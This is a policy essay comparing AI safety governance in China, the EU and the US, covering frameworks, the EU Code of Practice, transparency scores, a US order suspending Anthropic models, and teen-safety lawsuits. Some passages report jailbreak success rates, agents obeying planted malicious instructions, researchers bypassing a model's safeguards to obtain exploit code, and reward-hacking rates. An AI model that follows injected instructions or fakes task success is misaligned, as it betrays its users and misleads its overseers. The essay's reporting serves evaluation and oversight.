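Outside the binding rules, Chinese institutions have written a good deal about severe risks. The standards committee behind TC260-003 issued an AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version a year later. The framework is guidance, with no pass marks or penalties. It lists risks including the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the loss of human control, and it recommends countermeasures to developers.

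In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, also signed safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance with links to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams and have testers attack their models before release. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek was not among them.

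AI Frontiers also found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, including Zhipu AI, had fulfilled them. The commitments included publishing a safety framework. The French company Mistral also signed and had not published a framework by June 2026.

The most detailed Chinese text on severe risks comes from outside the large companies. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute that trains its own models, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It resembles the frameworks of American developers. For each risk, it sets a "yellow line", which gives early warning, and a "red line", which marks an intolerable level. Developers can release a model below the yellow line and keep monitoring it. A model that crosses the yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a restricted release.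 If it crosses the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

The laboratory then applied the framework to recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation of people, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical risks, the researchers could not rule out that most models had crossed the yellow line.

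*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated the tests in February 2026. It looks more closely at five areas: cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. Biological and chemical risks are not among them, so the least certain result from the first round still has no follow-up.

Concordia AI compares developers more regularly, through a monitoring platform that began in 2025 with 15 developers from several countries and covers cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. The group explains in *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* that developers' own assessments follow no common standard and that no independent party verifies them. According to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, the group's report on the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving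 while safety against loss of control stagnated. When the second version of the platform went live in July 2026, the group announced that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI has an interest in showing that its framework is needed, but its platform rates American and Chinese developers by the same tests, which few other evaluators do.

State bodies disagree with safety researchers about priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over very advanced AI but ranked it as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. The same think tank tested coding models and found that most had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its ranking helps explain why the filing rules contain no test for loss of control, though the result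 on coding models suggests that officials may be easier to persuade about cyber misuse.

ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT runs its own assessments, for which Chinese companies can register. These tests are voluntary, so they are more like the American testing agreements than the filing system.

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) observes that in both China and the United States, the people who know most about testing advanced models often lack the power to regulate, while the agencies with that power lack the skills. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory can test whether a model copies itself but cannot stop its release. The internet regulator can keep a chatbot offline, but it mostly examines the chatbot's answers.

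### Which companies publish tests

China's large commercial developers have published little on severe risks, and none of the three Chinese companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had published a safety framework by June 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory is the clear exception, but its models have far fewer users.

The three companies differ in their safety practices. The institute credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai with building some safety research into its products and having some protection against threats from models used inside the company. DeepSeek published safety results with its peer-reviewed paper on R1 in *Nature* in September 2025. DeepSeek rated the model's safety without its external risk-control system as moderate, about the level of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and said that adding the system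 raised the level considerably. The peer reviewers did not necessarily repeat the tests.

DeepSeek's results describe how one model behaved. They do not commit the company to any action if the next model turns out to be dangerous, so they are not a safety framework.

### Duties to the state or voluntary promises

The institute's reviewers credit Chinese developers for practices that domestic law requires, and say that each company's rating "largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". They also say that a company that defers entirely to government guidance in its strategy for highly advanced AI shows "complete passivity". One of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, is a professor at Renmin University in Beijing, so the panel was not made up only of Westerners unfamiliar with the Chinese system, though the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

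Their criticism is strongest where Chinese law sets no requirements. If a company does only what the regulator asks, and the regulator asks nothing about self-replication, then nobody is dealing with it. The clause dropped from the 2025 standard shows the weakness of waiting for instructions, because a company that relied on the rules would have had one less reason to think about deception or weapons after November 2025.

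A good reply is that companies have found voluntary pledges easier to abandon than duties to a regulator. The institute itself reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally pause development if their models approached a danger threshold. DeepSeek could stay out of the second round of voluntary commitments with no legal penalty, but it could not offer a public chatbot in China without filing it with a regulator. On this argument, a modest duty that lasts is worth more than an ambitious promise that a company drops when a competitor gets ahead.

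The reply holds for the 31 risks but not for catastrophic ones, for which Chinese companies have made voluntary commitments much like the American ones but usually less specific. The state can also drop a duty, as it did with the clause. To answer the reviewers' charge, the regulator would have to add severe risks to what it already tests, and it has the procedures to do that. Officials can already demand test accounts and send a model back for more training, and with the right expertise they could question a model about weapons as easily as about separatism.

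### How the models behave

If Chinese rules affect how developers build models, and not only what they file, Chinese models should do well on what the regulator tests and worse on what it ignores. This fits fairly well with the best-known comparison, an evaluation of DeepSeek's models against American ones that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published in September 2025. When testers used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Software agents running on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those running on American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many Chinese government narratives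 that CAISI judged inaccurate or misleading as the American models did.

Both Chinese standards require a model to refuse most of the forbidden questions in the test bank, but neither sets a pass mark for refusals under a jailbreak. A company could therefore satisfy its regulator with a model that refuses a plainly worded request but answers a disguised one. The rules could also explain the result on government narratives, since political questions feature heavily in the test bank. But the pattern could instead come from training data, or from DeepSeek spending less on safety in general.

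CAISI has an interest in the outcome, so tests by others are worth considering. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and the commerce secretary presented the findings as proof that relying on foreign AI is dangerous. In January 2025, researchers at the network company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on DeepSeek's R1, and it blocked none. Cisco sells products for securing AI systems, so it gains when models look unsafe. But Meta's Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model subject to quite different laws, did almost as badly as R1 on the same test. The prompts got past its safeguards in 96 percent of attempts, compared with 26 percent for OpenAI's o1-preview.

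So Chinese law alone cannot explain the jailbreak results. They also come from 2025 models, and companies replace their models within months. Alibaba did better than expected on public safety benchmarks, where the questions are mostly undisguised. One would predict this of a company whose regulator also asks undisguised questions.

DeepSeek itself found that its risk-control system made the service safer than the model alone. The Chinese regulator examines the service, but someone abroad who downloads the weights gets the model without the risk-control system unless they build their own.

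## Do one market's rules change practice in the others?

European rules are more likely than China's filing rules to affect users elsewhere, because they apply partly to the model itself. The best test so far is the Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Companies chose publicly whether to sign it, and several have since rewritten their safety frameworks.

The Code has clearly affected what some companies publish worldwide. Tests or safeguards that companies adopted because of it are much harder to find.

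### Who signed the Code

Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews on 1 August 2025 that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. By 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed in full, plus xAI, which had signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission gives no reason for the shorter list.

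Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI signed in full. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Z.ai are not listed as signatories. Amazon, IBM and Microsoft also signed, along with smaller European companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. The safety chapter probably makes little difference to most of the smaller companies, since it is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

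Meta refused to sign the EU AI Act's Code of Practice because of what it called legal uncertainties, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, also said the Code went far beyond the AI Act. xAI thought the safety chapter worthwhile but called the copyright provisions overbroad and other requirements harmful to innovation, according to LatestLY's *Elon Musk’s xAI Signs EU AI Act’s Code of Practice on Safety*.

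Signing required little change from companies that already did most of what the chapter requires. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed frontier safety policies in 2023, and a company piloted the first one that September, almost two years before the Code, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. When Anthropic announced in July 2025 that it would sign, it said the Code fitted its existing Responsible Scaling Policy, according to CADE's *Anthropic to sign EU’s General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) matches the Code's safety measures with what companies were already doing.

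A signature therefore doesn't show that the Code changed anything. Better evidence would be a measure that the Code requires, that other laws do not, and that a company adopted only after the Code appeared. Most of the measures in the Code's safety chapter don't qualify because California's SB 53 covers similar ground. According to CSET, the Georgetown University research centre, the Code requires providers to always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes versions of the first three but not harmful manipulation.

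### Harmful manipulation in four companies' frameworks

Harmful manipulation means using a model to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example to interfere in an election. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped treating it as a critical risk under its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. By then, the drafters of the Code had also downgraded testing for disinformation and threats to democracy from mandatory to voluntary, which worried some members of the European Parliament, according to Fortune (2025). But the final Code, published in July, made manipulation one of the four risks that signatories must assess.

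Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework on 22 September, about ten weeks later. It set a "critical capability level", a danger threshold, for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A company representative told Axios that Google had built a new set of tests with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

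In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described a randomised study of how well a model manipulates people and how readily it tries. One group used no AI, one talked to a model explicitly instructed to steer them, and one talked to a model without such instructions. The researchers measured attitudes before and after the experiment and also looked at what participants did. Recruiting people for randomised experiments takes far more effort than adding a paragraph to a policy, so Google did change its practice, and the results apply to its models wherever it sells them.

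It is harder to tell whether the Code caused this. Google had signed it, and the timing fits, but in September 2025 Google instead credited work with experts in industry, academia and government, and lessons from earlier versions. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, a footnote on the wider discussion of such frameworks cites British government guidance, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and an industry forum, but not the Code.

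The April version is structured much like the Code. Google now goes through five steps: identify a risk, assess it without safeguards, reduce it, assess what remains, and decide whether that is acceptable. Providers that follow the Code go through much the same sequence and repeat it until the risk is acceptable. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, says the clearer process makes it easier to see how Google carries out some of its regulatory obligations. The Code probably shaped how Google organised its framework and may have hastened the new threshold, but other signatories had the same reason to act and did less.

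OpenAI brought manipulation back in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026). It said the older Preparedness Framework would remain the basis for how it manages the most serious risks. The new document serves as both OpenAI's SB 53 framework and the public summary that goes with the Code. It defines systemic risk using California's figures for deaths and damage, and it lists the same four risks as the Code.

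OpenAI sets out three tiers of increasing danger for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than tests before release. The Code seems to have led OpenAI to cover manipulation in its public documents again, but not to bring back the tests.

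xAI is the only one of the four companies known to cite the Code for the change. In xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December and written to comply with SB 53, there were two main categories, malicious use and loss of control. Six months later, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) had harmful manipulation as a category of its own and a footnote citing the Code's safety chapter. Anthropic made a similar addition. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 without manipulation on the list of risks. By July 2026, on a page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic described the same framework as covering it.

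| Developer | Still without manipulation | Manipulation included | What the company describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Before September 2025 | September 2025 | An exploratory danger threshold and tests with human participants |
| OpenAI | April 2025 (after removing it) | May 2026 | Monitoring after release, with no risk tiers |
| xAI | December 2025 | June 2026 | A separate category of risk, with a citation of the Code |
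| Anthropic | December 2025 | By July 2026 | A risk that its compliance framework covers |

OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic had all signed the safety chapter by the end of summer 2025, but they changed their documents only in the months before August 2026, when the Commission could begin to fine providers. The prospect of fines may have mattered more than signing. This fits the view that pressure mostly changes documents rather than practice, since OpenAI, at least, kept much the same approach to testing. Google's experiments are the main evidence against this view.

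A company may also satisfy a regulator with little effect on its release decisions if it puts the regulator's categories in a separate compliance document and makes those decisions under its own policy. OpenAI describes the separation as a way to keep its own policy free to go beyond the law. The GovAI reviewer thought the separation at Anthropic and OpenAI unnecessary and welcomed Google's decision to keep one framework.

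### What a company can limit to one market

Tests that a developer runs once per model, like Google's on manipulation, carry over to every market. So do changes in training, because a refusal trained into a model's weights stays in place wherever the model is sold.

Weight security is even harder to limit to one country, since a thief needs only one copy. For models that reach its misuse thresholds, Google now recommends a standard that adds protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Its examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and a round-the-clock incident team. Applying these measures only to the computers that serve European customers would leave the same model exposed everywhere else. The standard can't be traced to the Code, though, because SB 53 also requires large developers to address weight security.

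Launch dates are easy to vary, and they do differ between countries. Google opened its chatbot Bard to about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold from the EU an upcoming model that could handle images, because it found the regulatory environment there unpredictable. Both cases came before the Code and had more to do with privacy than with dangerous abilities. The rules delayed products for European users or kept them away, while users elsewhere got them without any additional protection that European rules might have brought.

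Withholding a model from the EU may not free a signatory from the Code, however. In April 2026 Anthropic's cybersecurity models were not yet available in the EU, and the company was discussing them with the Commission. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that signatories must assess and mitigate risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe" (Landauro, 2026, *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*). If he is right, the Code covers more than what companies sell in Europe, and a signatory gains little by launching elsewhere first. No court has tested his interpretation. The models' absence from Europe is weak evidence that regulation delayed them, because Anthropic was limiting access to them everywhere.

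Companies sometimes apply one market's rule worldwide even when they could limit it to that market. In August 2026, as the AI Act's rules on marking AI-generated content took effect, Anthropic began adding a machine-readable mark to all of Claude's output worldwide, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. It had also signed a second voluntary EU code, which deals only with AI-generated content and has around 190 signatories.

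Siegmann and Anderljung had thought companies might label content worldwide to avoid looking dishonest. Anthropic also has a practical reason to do so, because it cannot know where its output will end up. An American agency can use Claude to write an advertisement that runs in Paris, for example. Marking everything is simpler than guessing, and users would not notice a hidden mark. Marking is the clearest case of a European rule changing a product worldwide. However, it takes little effort, and it concerns honesty about where content came from rather than the severe risks in the safety chapter.

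Rivals that have not signed the Code can also weaken signatories' safety practices. When Google decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether other companies already offer similar abilities with weaker safeguards. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protection. If a non-signatory released such a model, Google and OpenAI could relax their safeguards without violating their own policies. Google also believes its security recommendations will work only if the whole industry adopts them.

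### Do signatories disclose more?

If the Code improved disclosure, its signatories should have scored higher than non-signatories in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The eight companies that had signed at least the safety chapter averaged 45.0 out of 100. The other five, AI21 Labs, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta and Midjourney, averaged 33.8. Most of that 11.2-point gap comes from IBM, which scored 95. Without IBM, the signatories average 37.9, about 4 points more than the other five.

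Removing only IBM is a little unfair to the signatories, because AI21 Labs, with a score of 66, raises the non-signatories' average in the same way. Without either company, the gap is back to about 12 points. With so few companies, one or two can change the result a lot, and the overall relationship is weak. Whether a company signed accounts for between 5 and 6 percent of the variation in scores, which is less than the 8 percent or so that randomly dividing the 13 companies into groups of eight and five would account for on average.

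As with home country, it matters who wrote the report that the researchers scored.

| Who prepared the report | Signatories | Non-signatories |
|---|---|---|
| The company | 56.4 (Amazon, Google, IBM, OpenAI, Writer) | 48.5 (AI21 Labs, Meta) |
| The researchers | 26.0 (Anthropic, Mistral, xAI) | 24.0 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney) |
| Average of all | 45.0 | 33.8 |

The gap is 2 points among companies that the researchers assessed from public sources and about 8 among those that wrote their own reports, where IBM again accounts for the gap. Mistral and xAI, which signed the safety chapter, are among the three lowest scorers.

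The Code had also had little time to take effect. Wan and colleagues finished scoring before October 2025, about two months after the first companies signed, and they think the Code came too late to have caused the signatories' lead. They found that this lead came mostly from what companies disclose about a model after release, such as their usage policies. Companies that already published more probably found it easier to sign.

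### An American order that reached every market

A government can also affect foreign markets by restricting what its own companies offer there. The best example is the US directive of June 2026 on Anthropic's models, whose scope is clear from the company's statements.

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

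The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, getting the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It supported a law letting the government block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. It also warned that applying the standard used in this recall to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

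The government began restoring access to Mythos 5 on 26 June by approving it for some American organisations. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce".

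Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes several changes the company made in those weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When Fable 5 went back on sale, the classifier applied to users everywhere, although no other country had asked for it. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt reports of serious jailbreaks. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. The scale would take account of how much new ability an attacker gains, how many kinds of attack the technique helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easy it is to find.

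The order clearly changed safety practice, and faster than the Code has, but it is less clear that the change made anyone safer. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tried could reproduce the one exploit. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw look minor, but it says the government's own testers at CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

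The episode also shows that a government can restore access selectively when a company can separate its customers. Mythos 5 had a short list of known users, so the government could let some American organisations back in while foreign partners waited. Fable 5 was open to the public, so everyone lost and regained access at the same time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality. If developers build these controls, the next order of this kind could cut off foreign users and leave Americans with full access. The US government would then have less reason to settle the matter in under three weeks, because none of its own citizens would be waiting.

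## Consumer products, business customers and the safety measures each brings

The type of customer a developer serves predicts its score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index much better than its home country or its decision to sign the Code of Practice does. The four developers that sell their models only to businesses (AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer) average 68 out of 100. The seven that sell to both businesses and consumers average 30, and Meta and Midjourney, which count as consumer companies, average 22.5. These three groups account for about 63 percent of the variation in the 13 scores, while a random division into three groups would account for about 17 percent on average.

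Wan and colleagues attribute the difference to business buyers taking on some of a model's risks. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has little use for a description of its training data. IBM advertises to buyers worried about these risks by contrasting its models with others "trained on pirated data".

### Does selling to businesses make a developer more open?

All four business-focused companies wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise a score, while only three of the other nine did. Comparing only the seven companies that wrote their own narrows the gap from 39 points to 32, with the business-focused four averaging 68 and Google, OpenAI and Meta averaging about 36. Chance could produce a gap this large, though not often, since two of the 35 ways to pick four companies from those seven give an average of 68 or more.

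Amazon fits poorly with the explanation that business buyers push suppliers to be open. It scored 39, two points below Google, and the two companies match on 82 of the 100 indicators, although only Google also sells to consumers. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information behind 33 of the indicators.

Amazon and Google also train larger and more expensive models than the three companies at the top. IBM said its model cost about $10 million in total, and Writer said its own cost $7 to $8 million. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Wan and colleagues observe that developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about it. IBM and Writer may therefore be open partly because they are not competing to build the most capable model and have fewer secrets to protect from rivals.

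The choice of companies also favours business sellers, because it left out secretive business suppliers but kept secretive consumer and mixed companies. Cohere, Microsoft and Nvidia, which all do much of their trade with other companies, declined to take part, and the researchers did not score them. One company that declined, which the paper does not name, said this type of transparency was not appropriate for enterprise-focused companies, the opposite of what Wan and colleagues' explanation implies. The researchers did score six companies that had not written a report, but none of them sells only to businesses.

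The six companies whose reports the researchers wrote average 25. By a rough calculation, adding two reluctant business suppliers with scores of 25 would have lowered the business-focused average from 68 to 54, and adding three would have lowered it to 50. Business suppliers would still have scored higher than the mixed group, but by about 20 points instead of 38.

Wan and colleagues count a company as mixed if it has both an app in Google's Play Store and its own API for its flagship model. A company with only the app counts as a consumer company, and one with only the API counts as business-focused. This rule is easy to check, but the groups are crude because it does not account for where a company's revenue comes from. It puts Anthropic in the same group as OpenAI regardless of how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, and it counts Meta as a consumer company although many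 businesses download its models.

### What business buyers ask for

A bank choosing a language model will usually send the supplier a security questionnaire, ask for certificates and negotiate a contract. The contract typically settles whether the supplier may train on the bank's data, how quickly it must report a breach and how reliable the service must be. Common certificates include SOC 2, an auditor's report on how a company protects its customers' data, and ISO 27001, an international standard for information security. A newer standard, ISO 42001, covers a company's system for managing AI. Like the environmental certificate that Zeng and Eastin asked Chinese exporters about, it certifies the management system, so a company can hold it without any of its models having passed a specific test.

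Buyers may also want an indemnity, a promise by the supplier to cover a customer's legal costs. Since 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over what their models produce. An indemnity gives the supplier a direct financial reason to prevent the harm it covers.

Governments also buy models and can attach conditions to their purchases. President Trump's July 2025 order on language models for federal agencies sets two conditions, truthfulness and ideological neutrality, and neither involves testing for weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

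Most of these requirements protect the buyer's data, its service and its legal position. The transparency index suggests that business suppliers' openness also leans towards the buyer's interests. The table gives the average share of points in five areas, calculated from the scores Wan and colleagues published for each company. Anthropic and OpenAI are in the mixed group and also have their own column.

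| Area | Four business-focused companies | The same without IBM | Seven mixed companies | Two consumer companies | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired its training data | 67% | 56% | 14% | 17% | 17% |
| Computing power used | 58% | 44% | 11% | 11% | 0% |
| Risks and how the company tested for them | 60% | 47% | 23% | 10% | 60% |
| Safeguards in the model | 60% | 53% | 34% | 0% | 80% |
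| Protections for businesses that build on the model | 100% | 100% | 66% | 60% | 100% |

Business-focused companies have their largest leads on training data, where a buyer might inherit a copyright problem, and on computing power. All four earned full marks for protecting businesses that build on their models. They do not lead Anthropic and OpenAI on risks and safeguards. Without IBM, the other three score lower than those two companies on both.

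IBM's risk testing covers mostly everyday harms. The company earned every point in the index's risk category, and its report gives results for explicit content, deception, discrimination, harmful information, violence, substance abuse and leaks of personal information. These tests suit a company whose customers want to put a chatbot on their website. They include no separate test for help with biological weapons, for cyberattacks or for a model escaping control, and IBM has less reason to run one on a model that cost $10 million. A high score for disclosing risks therefore does not mean that business customers have persuaded a supplier to test for catastrophic ones.

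Buyers have more reason to care about severe risks when they use models as agents, which carry out tasks with access to files and accounts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker of 17 benchmarks that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Gray Swan's co-founder, Zico Kolter, said a company that hosts an open-weight model itself wants to know that the model has "reasonable alignment built in". One group of tests covers prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Within 15 attacks, testers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 percent of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3 percent of the time.

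Another group of tests covers reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8 percent of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Businesses have reason to avoid agents that fake their work, and researchers who worry about losing control of AI want to detect the same behaviour. Buyers who insisted on good results could therefore reduce some severe risks without meaning to. The wide range of results suggests few buyers have done so, and Nvidia's business customers have evidently not prevented a very poor result on prompt injection. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently, though it developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

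The tracker also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Ordinary buyers have much less reason to care about this. A retailer that uses a model to answer customers' emails loses no more than anyone else if a stranger uses the same model to work on a pathogen. The retailer would be paying for a precaution that mostly protects other people, and a supplier that skipped it could charge less.

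Large partners can have more at stake. Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, tested for a severe risk when its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. But Anthropic strengthened the safeguards only after the US government's order, so it is unclear whether commercial pressure alone would have been enough.

### OpenAI's protections for teenagers

Pressure over consumer products is easier to trace, because lawsuits and product launches have dates. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August. One week later, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025), OpenAI promised parental controls within a month. Yu (2025) connected the promise to the case in *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following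 family's lawsuit*. OpenAI released the controls on 29 September and announced them in *Introducing parental controls*.

OpenAI said the work was already under way, which is plausible because companies seldom take a feature from idea to launch in five weeks. The lawsuit more likely affected the timing, and perhaps the decision to commit to a public deadline, than the idea itself.

On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and protect children who use them. The order did not accuse any of them of breaking the law. OpenAI had promised parental controls nine days earlier, so the order cannot explain that promise. The order may have influenced OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published five days after it, which set out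 a plan to estimate users' ages and treat teenagers differently. Gulfshore Business' *OpenAI Launches Teen-Safe ChatGPT With Parental Controls* reported the plan as following the inquiry, but by then OpenAI was also defending the Raine case, so nobody outside the company can tell how much each influenced the plan.

Eleven months later, on 18 August 2026, the company released a separate version for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that the system moves users to this version automatically if they give an age between 13 and 17 or it estimates that they are under 18. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* lists the subjects that the teenage version treats more cautiously, including graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, risky viral challenges and unhealthy dieting. Parents who link their account to their child's can set quiet hours and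 turn off features such as image generation, but cannot read the conversations.

How well this works is disputed. The campaign group Common Sense Media rated the teenage version an "unacceptable risk" on 7 October. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports that a state complaint cites the group's finding that the chatbot offered no resource, not even a hotline, in 25 percent of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. OpenAI disputed the method and said some tests may have taken place before parental controls were fully active, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children*. Still, OpenAI has a product in 2026 that it lacked when the Raine family sued, and critics can test it.

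Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, followed by eight more states on 14 October, Texas on 23 October and Oregon on 17 November. Oregon puts its losses at $2.035 billion or more, about 2,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the October complaints treat the company's age rating for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research as part of this alleged deception. The complaints also use OpenAI's own admissions against it. Suits like these give a developer good reason to add safeguards, but also to say less about its risks and make fewer promises. Wan and colleagues similarly argue that risk reports can invite lawsuits from the people a model harms. Consumer exposure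 could therefore lower a company's transparency score while improving its product.

### Character.AI and what a lawsuit can win

Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. In October 2025, after more families had sued, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations with its characters for users under 18 by late November. That took about a year, compared with five weeks for OpenAI's parental controls, but it was a much costlier step because conversation is Character.AI's core product.

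Early in 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had a licensing deal with it, agreed to settle several of the families' cases. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January, and Pennsylvania followed in May over a chatbot that allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. In October the company filed for bankruptcy, which its chief executive blamed on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company also faced copyright claims over characters and changes in its leadership, according to Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

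The bankruptcy shows that a new owner may not keep the safeguards a company adopted under legal pressure. Two days after the filing, 40 state attorneys general formally notified the court of the safety and privacy problems that any buyer would have to deal with, according to National Law Review's *Privacy Tip #512*. Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) adds that the states want any sale to include protections for children. A buyer could also acquire the company's records of what users told its chatbots.

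A large company that can afford to settle may have to accept detailed terms. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay states up to $17 billion over ten years in a case about children's use of Facebook and Instagram, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). Meta must limit users under 18 to two hours a day by default and block them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent lifts the restriction. The settlement also requires an independent audit, a type of requirement that California's legislators had dropped from SB 53. Meta must give the auditor wide access and let the auditor speak to the attorneys general.

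The settlement also addresses the problem Tegmark described, that a careful company loses customers to its rivals. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the default limit for teenagers falls to one hour and Meta pays more. The case was about social media, but Bernard and Hendrix note that many claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. In the same month, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots.

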